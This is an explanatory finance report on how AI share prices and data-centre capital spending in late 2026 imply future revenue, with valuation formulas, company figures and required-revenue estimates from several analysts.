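# What AI valuations and capital spending imply about future revenue and growth

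## How a price or an investment carries a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) that writes text and computer code runs on many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are large buildings that hold computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Companies must build and equip these centres before they can sell what the centres produce. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calls AI's near-term economic footprint "strikingly physical", though public debate treats AI mostly as software.

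Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up company forecasts for 2026 and get $755 billion of capital spending by five American firms: Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, here mainly chips, data centres and power equipment. Investors have bid up the combined market value of AI companies, the price of all their shares, to many trillions of dollars.

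Few investors would pay current prices for AI companies, and few companies would build so much for AI, without expecting customers to spend a great deal on it in the years to come. An analyst can therefore work backwards from the price or the investment to the revenue that would justify it, and then ask whether that revenue is plausible.

### What the buyer of a share is buying

A share is a claim on part of a company's future payouts. The security analyst John Burr Williams wrote in 1938 that a stock "is worth only what you can get out of it", according to CFA Institute's *The Theory of Investment Value* (2012), an essay on his book of the same name. Many young technology companies pay their shareholders no cash dividends. Williams argued that earnings a company keeps and reinvests either produce dividends later or are "money lost".

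Many people buy shares only to resell them at a higher price, without thinking about dividends. Gordon (1959), in *Dividends, Earnings, and Stock Prices*, accepted that this might be the most common motive, but argued that the resale price will itself depend on the dividends and earnings people expect at the time of resale. That holds as long as some later buyer cares about income. If each buyer counts only on selling to the next, the price no longer reflects any forecast of revenue, which Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, give as one of the standard meanings of a bubble.

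Spending on a data centre implies a forecast more directly than a price does. The owner pays at the start and recovers the money through years of sales, while the chips depreciate, or lose value, as they wear out and fall behind newer ones. Wachter and Wachter rely on the textbook rule that a firm keeps building until its managers expect the last dollar spent to earn, each year, the return its funders require plus depreciation. If, for illustration, funders want 10% and the equipment loses a fifth of its value in a year, that dollar has to bring in about 30 cents a year after running costs. Wachter and Wachter therefore treat the spending as evidence of expected profits, and write that the five firms "risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow commensurately". Smaller companies take the same risk with fewer resources to absorb a loss. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI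 compute*, in November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced an investment in American computing infrastructure worth more than five times its yearly revenue at the time.

Share prices and building plans come from different people and can mislead in different ways. A share price moves daily with the opinions of whoever trades, and a shareholder who loses faith can sell within seconds. The owner of a half-built data centre can't get out so easily, so capital spending is a stronger sign of belief, though belief may not be the only motive. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, argues in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026) that companies spent their hundreds of billions partly because they believed in AI and partly because they feared missing out. A manager who builds because competitors are building may have no firm revenue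 figure in mind.

### Three layers and one customer's dollar

The AI industry has three layers. Chipmakers design and make the processors. Cloud providers, often called hyperscalers, buy those processors, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power. Labs train the AI models and sell access to them. The BIS, a bank for central banks, uses a finer division in which computing power, cloud infrastructure and data feed into foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks, and applications for users are built on those models. Three layers are enough for tracing payments, since the labs sell many of the applications themselves. Some companies work in more than one layer. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud business and builds models.

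Suppose, with invented figures, that a law firm pays a lab $100 for a month's use of a model. The lab keeps $40 for its staff, its research and perhaps a profit, and pays $60 to the cloud provider whose machines ran the model. The cloud provider spends $15 on electricity, buildings and people, and the remaining $45 goes towards the cost of the chips, which it has already paid to the chipmaker. The three companies together record $205 of sales, but only $100 of that is end revenue, the money that comes from customers outside the industry who want to use AI rather than sell it.

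The chipmaker received its money well before the law firm paid its bill, possibly years before. Chip sales can therefore reach records while end revenue is still small, but they will continue only if cloud providers choose to order again. Catalyst's *Follow the Money*, an investor's map of the industry, describes the revenue of chipmakers and their suppliers as a direct function of the cloud providers' capital spending. It says that spending is sustained by the sale of tokens, the fragments of words by which labs measure and bill the use of a model. The cash profit on tokens has to exceed the depreciation on everything the industry has built. A cloud provider's order for chips is thus a forecast of demand from the labs' customers, and the price of a chipmaker's shares is a forecast of the cloud providers' future orders.

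### Present value and the discount rate

Investors must compare money at different dates to turn a forecast into a price, or a price into a forecast. A payment of $100 due next year is worth less than $100 today, because cash could earn something in the meantime and the payment might never arrive. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for both the waiting and the risk. At a discount rate of 10%, $100 due in one year is worth $100 ÷ 1.10, or $90.91, today, and $100 due in ten years is worth $38.55.

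The present value of a company is the sum of all its future cash flows, each reduced in this way:

PV = CF₁/(1 + r) + CF₂/(1 + r)² + CF₃/(1 + r)³ + …

Here CF₁ is the first year's cash flow, meaning the cash left for the owners after costs, taxes and new investment. CF₂ is the second year's cash flow, and so on, and r is the discount rate. Since nobody can forecast every future year, analysts usually estimate the first few years individually and use a single amount, the terminal value, for all the years after that. Wang and Chen set out the calculation for AI companies in this form.

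Most of a fast-growing company's price tends to come from the later years that a forecast lumps together. OpenStax's *Dividend Discount Models (DDMs)*, a chapter of a free finance textbook, gives the example of a company whose $14 dividend grows by 13% a year for five years and by 5% a year after that. At a discount rate of 12%, the share is worth about $291. About $220 of that, or three quarters, comes from dividends more than five years away.

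If cash flows grow at one steady rate g for ever, the endless sum collapses into a short expression, the constant-growth formula, which many textbooks call the Gordon growth model:

Price = CF₁/(r − g)

The price is next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. For a share with a $1 dividend due next year and a 10% discount rate, the price is $1 divided by the difference between 10% and the growth rate.

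| Yearly growth, for ever | Price of the share |
|---|---|
| 4% | $16.67 |
| 5% | $20.00 |
| 6% | $25.00 |
| 8% | $50.00 |
| 9% | $100.00 |

With a discount rate of 10%, raising the growth forecast from 5% to 6% raises the price by a quarter, and raising it from 8% to 9% doubles the price. Only the difference between the two rates matters, so the closer growth comes to the discount rate, the more a small change in the forecast moves the price. Payne and Finch, writing for finance teachers, warn that errors in the result increase at an increasing rate, and that students should understand this before they plug in numbers.

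The formula can also give the growth rate that a price implies. A buyer who pays $25 for this share and wants a return of 10% a year needs growth of 6% a year for ever, while one content with 9% needs only 5%. The price fixes only the difference between the required return and the growth rate, four percentage points, which is one reason why a market value does not imply a single figure for future revenue.

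Uncertainty about growth also raises the price, even if the average forecast stays the same. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* supposes that growth is equally likely to be 4% or 6%. The average growth rate is still 5%, but the average of the two prices is $20.83, compared with $20 if growth were certain to be 5%. If the two possibilities are 1% and 9%, the average price rises to $55.56. The economists Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi applied this arithmetic to the technology shares of the late 1990s and obtained prices not far from those investors paid. A very high price can therefore reflect a modest central forecast with a small chance of enormous growth.

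Gordon's formula gives no finite price once growth reaches the discount rate, because the denominator falls to zero. Gordon made it a condition that the required return exceed the growth rate. This hardly matters for a single company, because no company can outgrow the economy forever. It matters for AI because some researchers think the whole economy might, for a time, grow faster than any discount rate investors normally use.

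### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Karnofsky (2016), writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave more concrete descriptions, each of which would probably qualify, such as AI systems that can do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. His colleague Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who read the definition imagined too small a change. He blamed popular talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much milder.

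*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of 30% a year, ten times the recent rate of about 3%. World output now doubles every 20 to 30 years, and under explosive growth it would double every two to three. Over a decade, growth of 3% a year makes the world economy about a third larger, while growth of 30% makes it almost fourteen times as large. Davidson illustrates the difference with electrification, which took Britain and the United States about 70 years and would have taken seven at ten times the speed.

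The terms overlap, and writers sometimes merge them. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, used "transformative AI" for AI that pushes world economic growth to 20–30% a year. In Karnofsky's broader sense, a surveillance or weapons technology could be transformative without ever producing growth on that scale. The distinction matters for anyone reading share prices because investors earn money from AI only if it produces revenue that companies can keep, and a technology can change the world without doing that.

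### What a consistency check is

A consistency check tests whether the same future could justify several prices or plans at once. A single share price is hard to refute, because if it requires the company to win half of its market, shareholders can argue that it will. That defense fails when three competitors' prices each require half of the same market. *The Big Market Delusion* (Cornell and Damodaran, 2020) gives a reason to expect such conflicts. Large new markets attract overconfident founders and investors, each sure of winning, so the companies are overpriced as a group, even if a few deserve their price.

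*The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* (Damodaran, 2019) describes such a check on online advertising companies in August 2015. For each listed company, Damodaran fixed the cost of capital, the profit margin and the investment needed per dollar of sales, then raised the growth rate until the present value equalled the market value. To justify their market values, Facebook needed revenue of about $129 billion in 2025, and all the companies on his list together needed $523 billion. On what he considered optimistic assumptions, he estimated that the whole online advertising market would be $466 billion that year, so he concluded that investors had overpriced the group.

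Facebook, by then renamed Meta, reported revenue of about $135 billion for 2023, two years earlier than its 2015 price required. Damodaran's market total was also a forecast, and it could be too low just as the prices could be too high. A failed check shows that two expectations conflict, but not which one is wrong. Similarly, Wang and Chen write that when an AI share looks too expensive, either investors have mispriced it or the analyst's model has left something out.

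For AI, the check has to start with whether customers could pay what the spending requires. The revenue that would repay the data centres must come from businesses and households, so it must either fit within their current budgets or come from larger ones. The valuations of the different layers of the industry must also be compared. A chipmaker's valuation depends on cloud providers continuing to buy chips, a cloud provider's on labs paying their rent for computing, and a lab's on keeping a good margin after paying that rent. Cheap computing would help labs and hurt chipmakers, so a future that justifies the highest valuation in one layer may undermine the valuation in another.

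Any future that passes this comparison must also be consistent with the rest of the economy. Trillions of dollars of yearly AI revenue would be a large share of a world economy growing at 3%, but a small share after a few years of explosive growth. Interest rates are separate evidence because they reflect what lenders expect. People who expect much higher incomes have less reason to save at today's rates, so expectations of rapid growth should push rates up. Researchers dispute how strong this effect should be. In the model of Wachter and Wachter, the prospect of further AI booms raises the return on safe lending by only about half a percentage point, but raises the extra return investors demand for holding shares by about three.

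Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), in *The AI boom*, a post on the European Central Bank's blog, note that railways, electricity, radio and the internet all transformed the economy, yet shares in them soared and then fell. They attribute this partly to risk, not only to folly. While a technology is small, investors can spread its risk across many other holdings. Once the whole economy depends on it, they cannot, so they demand a higher return, which lowers prices even if profits arrive as hoped. A fall in AI shares would therefore not by itself show that the revenue forecast behind today's prices was mistaken.

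## What the industry spends, earns and is worth in late 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, making it the first major AI lab with its own share price. All three layers of the industry (AI chips, AI data centres and AI models) then had market values. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Becomes World’s 7th Most Valuable Company After IPO* (2026) gives the world's ten most valuable listed companies at that day's close. Eight of them work in at least one of these layers, and those eight were together worth about $20.4 trillion.

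That total includes businesses other than AI, such as Microsoft's office software, Amazon's groceries and SpaceX's rocket launches. It also counts some wealth twice. Google and Nvidia are among seven partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's stock, so part of Anthropic's value is also part of theirs.

The table contains several kinds of figures. Reported figures come from a company's accounts for a past period. A run rate is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, which assumes that revenue will stay at that level. Guidance is a company's forecast of its own spending and sales. Estimates for whole groups of companies come from outside analysts.

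| Layer | Measure | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia's revenue, quarter to 25 October | $115.8 billion | Reported |
| Chipmakers | Nvidia's net income, same quarter | $65.3 billion | Reported |
| Chipmakers | Nvidia's revenue, following quarter | about $130 billion | Company forecast |
| Chipmakers | Market values | Nvidia $3.5 trillion, Broadcom $1.7 trillion, TSMC $1.7 trillion | Share prices, 19 November |
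| Cloud providers | Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, third quarter | over $210 billion | Reported |
| Cloud providers | Capital spending by the same four, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |
| Cloud providers | Capital spending by nine providers, 2026 | $957 billion | Analysts' estimate |
| Cloud providers | Capital spending by nine providers, 2027 | over $1.5 trillion | Analysts' estimate |
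| Cloud providers | Market values | Microsoft $3.7 trillion, Alphabet $3.3 trillion, Amazon $2.8 trillion, SpaceX $1.9 trillion | Share prices, 19 November |
| Labs | Anthropic's revenue, nine months to 30 September | $33.2 billion | Reported |
| Labs | Anthropic's revenue, second quarter, multiplied up to a year | over $65 billion | Run rate |
| Labs | Anthropic's net loss, nine months to 30 September | $104 billion | Reported, mostly not cash |
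| Labs | OpenAI's revenue, end of November, multiplied up to a year | about $50 billion | Run rate, from press reports |
| Labs | Anthropic's market value | $1.8 trillion | Share price, 19 November |

Meta and Oracle were not in Bloomberg's top ten by market value, so neither was worth more than about $1.7 trillion. OpenAI is still private, so it has no daily market price.

### Chipmakers

Nvidia designs the processors that do most of the computing in AI data centres, and its sales measure AI spending more directly than any other large company's. It reported $115.8 billion of revenue for the quarter, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier, and kept more than half of it as profit. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue.

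secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing with the American market regulator, divides the data-centre sales by customer. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of equipment. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, while sales to the largest companies rose by about 70%. Nvidia therefore depends more than it did on customers that lack a search engine or an online shop to pay for their chips if AI revenue disappoints.

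Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, a rise of 12%. Because that quarter has an extra week, sales per week would rise by only about 4%, from about $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Revenue had grown by 20% the quarter before. The forecast excludes data-centre computing sales to China, and companies often set such targets low enough to beat. Nvidia is much more optimistic about the fiscal year that begins in early 2027, when it now expects revenue to grow by about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

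Nvidia has backed that outlook by increasing its supply commitments, the purchases it has promised to make from suppliers, from $279 billion to $390 billion. In the latest quarter, the goods it sold cost it about 25% of its revenue. If that ratio held, $390 billion of supplies would go into products that sell for roughly $1.5 trillion, though the contracts may run for several years and some of the money may buy factory capacity rather than parts.

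The accounting for Nvidia's October quarter is not yet finished. Companies announce their results first and file a fuller report with the regulator later, and The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell on news that it was delaying the fuller report. The announced numbers may still be right, but they are a little less certain than a normal quarter's.

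The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips that Nvidia and others design, and Broadcom helps large customers design their own AI chips. Nvidia pays TSMC out of what it charges cloud providers, so adding the chipmakers' revenues together would count the same chip more than once. TSMC and Broadcom also have large businesses outside AI, TSMC in phone processors and Broadcom in software, so only part of each company's $1.7 trillion valuation depends on the data-centre boom.

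### Cloud providers

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the quarterly capital spending of the four largest American buyers. In the third quarter of 2026 Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion, together 84% more than a year before. In January the four planned to spend about $640 billion over the year, and by July they planned to spend at least $720 billion. The upper end of their planned range fell by $5 billion in October, when Microsoft trimmed its plan because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet also expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars together in 2027.

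Some of that money has little to do with AI. Amazon's total of $78.7 billion includes its warehouses and delivery network. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion. Alphabet put nearly all of its spending into computing. About 65% of that went on servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet expects to use for six years, and 35% on data centres, whose parts last from seven to 40 years.

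Leases complicate the totals further. If a company rents a data centre under a contract that covers most of the equipment's useful life, accountants call it a finance lease and treat it much like a purchase made with borrowed money. Amazon's $78.7 billion for the quarter includes such leases, but its forecast of about $220 billion for the year covers only cash spending. The range of $720 to $740 billion therefore mixes figures with and without leases, and it would be higher if every company counted them.

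Contracts that have not yet started appear in neither measure. Meta owns a fifth of two data-centre projects that should cost $41 billion together, and it will pay rent from 2029 on the one in Louisiana and from 2028 on the one in Texas. The investors who own the other four fifths pay for their share, and Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's fifth would appear in its reported capital spending. At the end of September Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases that had yet to begin and similar obligations. These sums will turn into capital spending, rent and running costs over several years, so they can't be added to the yearly forecasts.

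Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a wider count by the research firm TrendForce, which covers nine companies: the same four, Oracle, and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. TrendForce expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026, slightly more than twice the 2025 figure, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027. It now forecasts 60% growth for 2027, up from 50% earlier. The 2026 figure is mostly settled, since the year is nearly over and the largest companies have reported their spending for three quarters of it, but the 2027 figure depends on orders that the companies could still cut. Neither count includes SpaceX or the many smaller firms that rent out AI computing.

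The cloud providers' AI revenue is much harder to establish, because they report it together with revenue from ordinary services such as storage and databases. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, grew by 48% in the third quarter, and Google Cloud's more than doubled (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Amazon believes that AWS can grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars of yearly revenue within five to ten years. Amazon's managers also say that customers who buy AI use more of the ordinary services, which would make any division between the two somewhat arbitrary. The AI labs are also large customers of the clouds, so part of this growth is not end revenue.

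Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports one attempt to isolate the AI part. Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings compared what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX had spent with what they had taken in from AI since 2024, and found a gap of nearly $1 trillion. Any loss is smaller than that, because the comparison sets the full price of a server bought this summer against only a few months of sales, when most of its working life is still ahead. The gap is the additional revenue the companies need for the spending to pay off.

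By Fitzgerald's count, free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) at the four largest American buyers fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon went from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone, partly because of a European fine and a build-up of inventory. A company can report healthy profits in the same quarter because the accounts spread a server's cost over the six years it is used, while the cash is spent at once. Profits will come under pressure later, as the depreciation on this year's purchases reaches the accounts.

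### Labs

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range it had first suggested. The sale raised about $79.4 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, for a market value of about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Bloomberg rounds this to $1.8 trillion and calls it fully diluted, meaning it includes shares people have a right to receive later, such as through employee stock options, as well as existing ones.

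Anthropic's reported market value depends heavily on how its shares are counted. On 3 December, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave a share price of about $122 and a value of nearly $2.2 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. The same day, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, gave a price of about $119 and a value of $1.57 trillion, which implies about 13 billion. The larger count is better for comparing the company's value with its future profits, because everyone with a claim to shares will eventually have a claim to those profits.

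Anthropic's run rate is very different from its revenue over a full year. Revenue for the whole of 2025 was $4.6 billion, and the operating loss was nearly twice that. In the first nine months of 2026 revenue reached $33.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. That is equivalent to $44 billion a year, but Peck puts the run rate at more than $65 billion as early as the second quarter. Sales were growing so quickly that the latest weeks were far above the average.

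Anthropic took in about $35 billion in the twelve months to September, so its value on 19 November was around fifty times its past year's revenue and less than 28 times its run rate. Both multiples are accurate, but the shares look much cheaper on the second, which assumes that customers will keep buying at the latest pace.

Oreskovic attributes most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss to the way the company accounted for its convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. When a company's value rises sharply, the shares it owes those lenders become worth far more, and its accounts can show the increase as a loss even though no cash has left the company. The loss from running the business was much smaller.

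Anthropic's share prospectus lists $900 billion in commitments for leases and other agreements for computing power and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). The $70 billion is about twice Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months and slightly more than its run rate. The share sale and the partners' $26 billion together bring in about $105 billion, enough to pay for eighteen months of computing at that pace without any revenue from customers. After that, Anthropic will need much more revenue or more investors.

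Less is public about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It ended November with about $50 billion of annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The target was therefore a little over $60 billion. These numbers come from press reports of internal figures, and they will remain the best available until OpenAI issues a prospectus. It does not plan to list its shares before 2027.

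The two labs' run rates add up to about $115 billion a year, though Anthropic's figure is several months older and has probably risen since. The four largest American cloud providers will spend more than six times that on capital equipment this year. This means the industry is building for customers it does not yet have. The ratio alone doesn't show that the spending is a mistake, because other companies also sell AI and the buildings will serve customers for decades.

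### How share prices moved from September to December

Investors were still optimistic in September, and Meta's shares reached a one-year high on the 23rd. The market's reaction was mixed when the cloud providers published their results at the end of October. Alphabet's cloud revenue had doubled, but its shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, losing about $500 billion of market value, because earnings fell short of expectations and growth in its search business slowed to 12%. Amazon's shares fell roughly 7% after it reported, while Microsoft's rose about 4%.

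Nvidia's value fell 4.2% the next day to $4.93 trillion, which let Apple overtake it, according to The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026). In November Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the best-known champion of the AI boom, left as chief executive after a scandal over his private life. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily. By 19 November Nvidia was worth $3.5 trillion, 29% less than at the end of October.

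Part of that fall reflects problems across the whole industry. Oreskovic mentions a public backlash against data centres, and Ortutay adds that voters in Texas and Georgia had just elected governors who promised to stop new construction. But Alphabet, which would suffer from the same problems, slipped only from roughly $3.4 trillion after its bad day in October to $3.3 trillion on 19 November. Most of Nvidia's decline therefore looks particular to Nvidia. It came while the company was reporting doubled sales and raising its forecast, so investors had either stopped believing the forecast or begun to demand a higher return for the risk of relying on it, and the price alone can't show which.

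Anthropic's shares rose instead, gaining about 11% on 27 November and almost 16% on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). By 3 December they were around a quarter above their first closing price. Anthropic's fully diluted value had risen by some $400 billion in two weeks.

On 4 December the sell-off returned to the chipmakers. Nvidia fell by 7.8% on the reports about its late filing, a day after senators questioned Huang about the suspected diversion of its chips. AMD and Broadcom fell by about as much, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026), and Oracle's shares dropped to their lowest price in more than three years. Most shares outside technology held up better. The news that OpenAI had missed a revenue target came out at the same time. OpenAI is not publicly traded,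 but disappointed investors could sell shares in its suppliers.

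## The revenue that capital spending requires

Required revenue is the revenue that capital spending must bring in to earn a stated return. It depends on the price of the equipment, how many years the equipment will earn money, the yearly return its funders want, and the cash margin, which is the share of each dollar of sales left after running costs such as electricity, repairs and staff.

Suppose a chip costs $100 and lasts five years, and its funders want 10% a year. The owner needs five equal yearly sums of cash that repay the $100 and also pay 10% on whatever part of it is still outstanding. Each of those sums is $26.38. After one year the owner owes the funders $110, pays them $26.38 and still owes $83.62. The 10% then applies only to this smaller debt, and the fifth payment clears it. The general formula is:

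Yearly cash = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here P is the price, r the required return and n the life in years. The textbook rule of return plus depreciation gave about 30 cents a year for each dollar spent, because it applies the return to the full price every year. The level payment is lower, about 26 cents, because each payment reduces the balance on which the return is owed. Dividing the payment by the cash margin gives the revenue required. A company that keeps 60 cents in cash from each dollar of sales must sell about $44 of computing a year to pay for a $100 chip.

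### One year of building, and five

The four largest American cloud providers plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Suppose 60% goes on chips and related equipment that last five years, 40% goes on buildings and power equipment that last twenty, and funders want a 10% annual return.

| | Chips | Buildings and power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $444 billion | $296 billion | $740 billion |
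| Yearly cash needed per dollar spent | 26.4 cents | 11.7 cents | |
| Yearly cash needed | $117 billion | $35 billion | $152 billion |
| Yearly revenue needed at a 60% cash margin | $195 billion | $58 billion | $253 billion |

Five such years would cost $3.7 trillion. With all five years' equipment running, the companies would need about $760 billion of cash a year, which would take $1.27 trillion of annual revenue. In the sixth year the first chips wear out, and the companies must replace them or shrink.

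If chips last only three years instead of five, each dollar spent on them has to bring in 40 cents a year, and the revenue needed for a single year's spending rises from $253 billion to $356 billion. If yearly spending stayed at $740 billion, the companies would need about $1.18 trillion in revenue in the fifth year. That is slightly less than if chips lasted five years, because the two oldest batches would no longer be in use, but the companies would have to earn it with two fifths fewer chips. To keep as many chips running as in the five-year case, they would have to spend $740 billion a year on chips alone and take in about $1.78 trillion. Shorter chip lives therefore raise what customers must pay for each hour of computing.

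The 60/40 split slightly understates the share spent on chips. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions*, which forecasts $7.6 trillion of AI investment from 2026 to 2031, puts computing equipment at about 65% of the total in 2026 and 69% in 2031. A 70/30 split would raise the $253 billion to $271 billion. But the $740 billion includes some spending that AI customers do not have to repay, such as Amazon's warehouses.

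### Bernstein and Cummings

Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, calculate required revenue for six companies: the four largest American cloud providers, Oracle and SpaceX. They take each year's AI spending as given and solve for the revenue whose present value would repay it, using two targets. The lower target is to break even after discounting at the weighted average cost of capital, which means the spending also earns the blended return that a company's lenders and shareholders expect. The higher target is to match the return that the companies earn on their existing businesses.

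They estimate that the six have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and taken in $277 billion of AI revenue. Over the next six years, the companies would need $2.4 trillion of AI revenue to break even and $3.8 trillion to match their existing businesses. The simple formula gives a similar figure, about $2.1 trillion over six years, for $1.2 trillion of spending with the split, lives, return and margin of the worked example.

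The companies need the most revenue at the start, because the chips lose their value within five or six years. In the next year they would need $520–850 billion. That is three to four and a half times what Bernstein and Cummings think they made this year, which implies about $180 billion this year. The two economists also write that AI revenue must grow 13- to 45-fold in six years. But the $2.4 trillion needed over six years is about 13 times this year's revenue, so the 13-fold figure seems to compare six years of revenue with one. Averaged over the six years, the requirement is $400–630 billion a year, or roughly two to three and a half times this year's revenue. Peck repeated a more extreme version, that revenue must triple or quadruple every year for a decade, which cannot be right because tripling for ten years would multiply revenue by 59,000.

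Those sums cover only the money already spent. When Bernstein and Cummings add forecasts of $5.7 trillion in spending from 2026 to 2030, the required revenue rises to between $13.1 trillion and $18.7 trillion over ten years. The lower figure is about as much as these companies earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

The spending forecast is similar to others. The yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* add up to about $5.4 trillion for the same five years, and Goldman's add up to nearly $5.9 trillion. But the companies have not yet placed most of those orders. If revenue disappoints in 2028, they can buy fewer chips in 2029, which would lower the revenue required. The full $13.1 trillion is needed only if the companies spend as much as forecast.

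The estimate also depends on the cost of capital, which the model holds roughly steady, although Peck notes that interest rates were rising in September. A higher rate would raise the required revenue, as would leaving out circular revenue, the sales to companies that share an ownership stake with the seller. Bernstein and Cummings accept that AI is useful but doubt the timetable, because firms need years to rearrange their work around a new technology. In 1900 electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power in factories, and it took about thirty more years to reach 80%. Cummings told Peck that he expects trillions of dollars of profits eventually, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline".

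### Why Goldman Sachs is more hopeful

Two teams at Goldman Sachs published estimates in the same month. Ryan Hammond, a strategist, told clients that the largest American builders of AI infrastructure need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even, according to 界面's *高盛：美国AI巨头未来需实现3000亿美元年AI收入才能覆盖巨额投资* (2026). Eric Sheridan's internet and technology team estimated that a 15% return would require $1.42 trillion of revenue over the three years from 2028 to 2030, according to 张's *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

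*高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, a second article on that site, by 赵, sets out the calculation. The same six companies spend $1.73 trillion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027, 70% of it on equipment that lasts five years and 30% on land and buildings, which the bank assumes are written off over fifteen. That gives $276 billion of depreciation a year. A 15% return after tax requires $129.5 billion, or $164 billion before tax. A gigawatt of capacity (roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor) costs about $42 billion to build, so the spending buys about 41 gigawatts. Each costs $836 million a year to run, or about $34 billion in total. To cover depreciation, running costs and the return, the companies need about $475 billion in revenue a year.

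The 15% applies to $863 billion, the average yearly spending, not the full $1.73 trillion. By 2029 depreciation would have cut the equipment's book value to about $1 trillion, so this base is low but not absurd. In the level-payment formula, the same cash is a return of 11% to 12% a year on everything spent. At a return of zero, the bank's requirement falls to about $900 billion over three years, or $300 billion a year, the same as Hammond's figure. Goldman's break-even therefore recovers the money spent but gives the funders no return, a lower standard than Bernstein and Cummings set. The two economists estimate that the companies' AI revenue this year is about 60% of that break-even.

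Running costs explain much of the remaining difference. They take only about 7% of revenue in Sheridan's calculation, which leaves a cash margin of 93%. A company that rents out computing power and pays only for electricity and on-site staff might reach that margin, but one that also pays for research, engineers and sales staff will not. At a 60% margin, the same equipment would need to bring in about $730 billion of revenue a year, or 42 cents for each dollar spent. That is almost exactly what Bernstein and Cummings calculate the six companies need next year to break even.

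Goldman is hopeful mainly because of orders. At the end of June, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about $1.69 trillion of signed contracts that they had yet to deliver, two and a half times as much as a year earlier. To earn 15% on their part of the spending, the three companies need about $1 trillion of revenue from 2028 to 2030, or 59% of that backlog. The share is about 40% for Microsoft, 68% for Amazon and 78% for Alphabet. Amazon also expects its servers, which last five or six years, to pay for themselves in about three, and SpaceX reports a payback of about one year.

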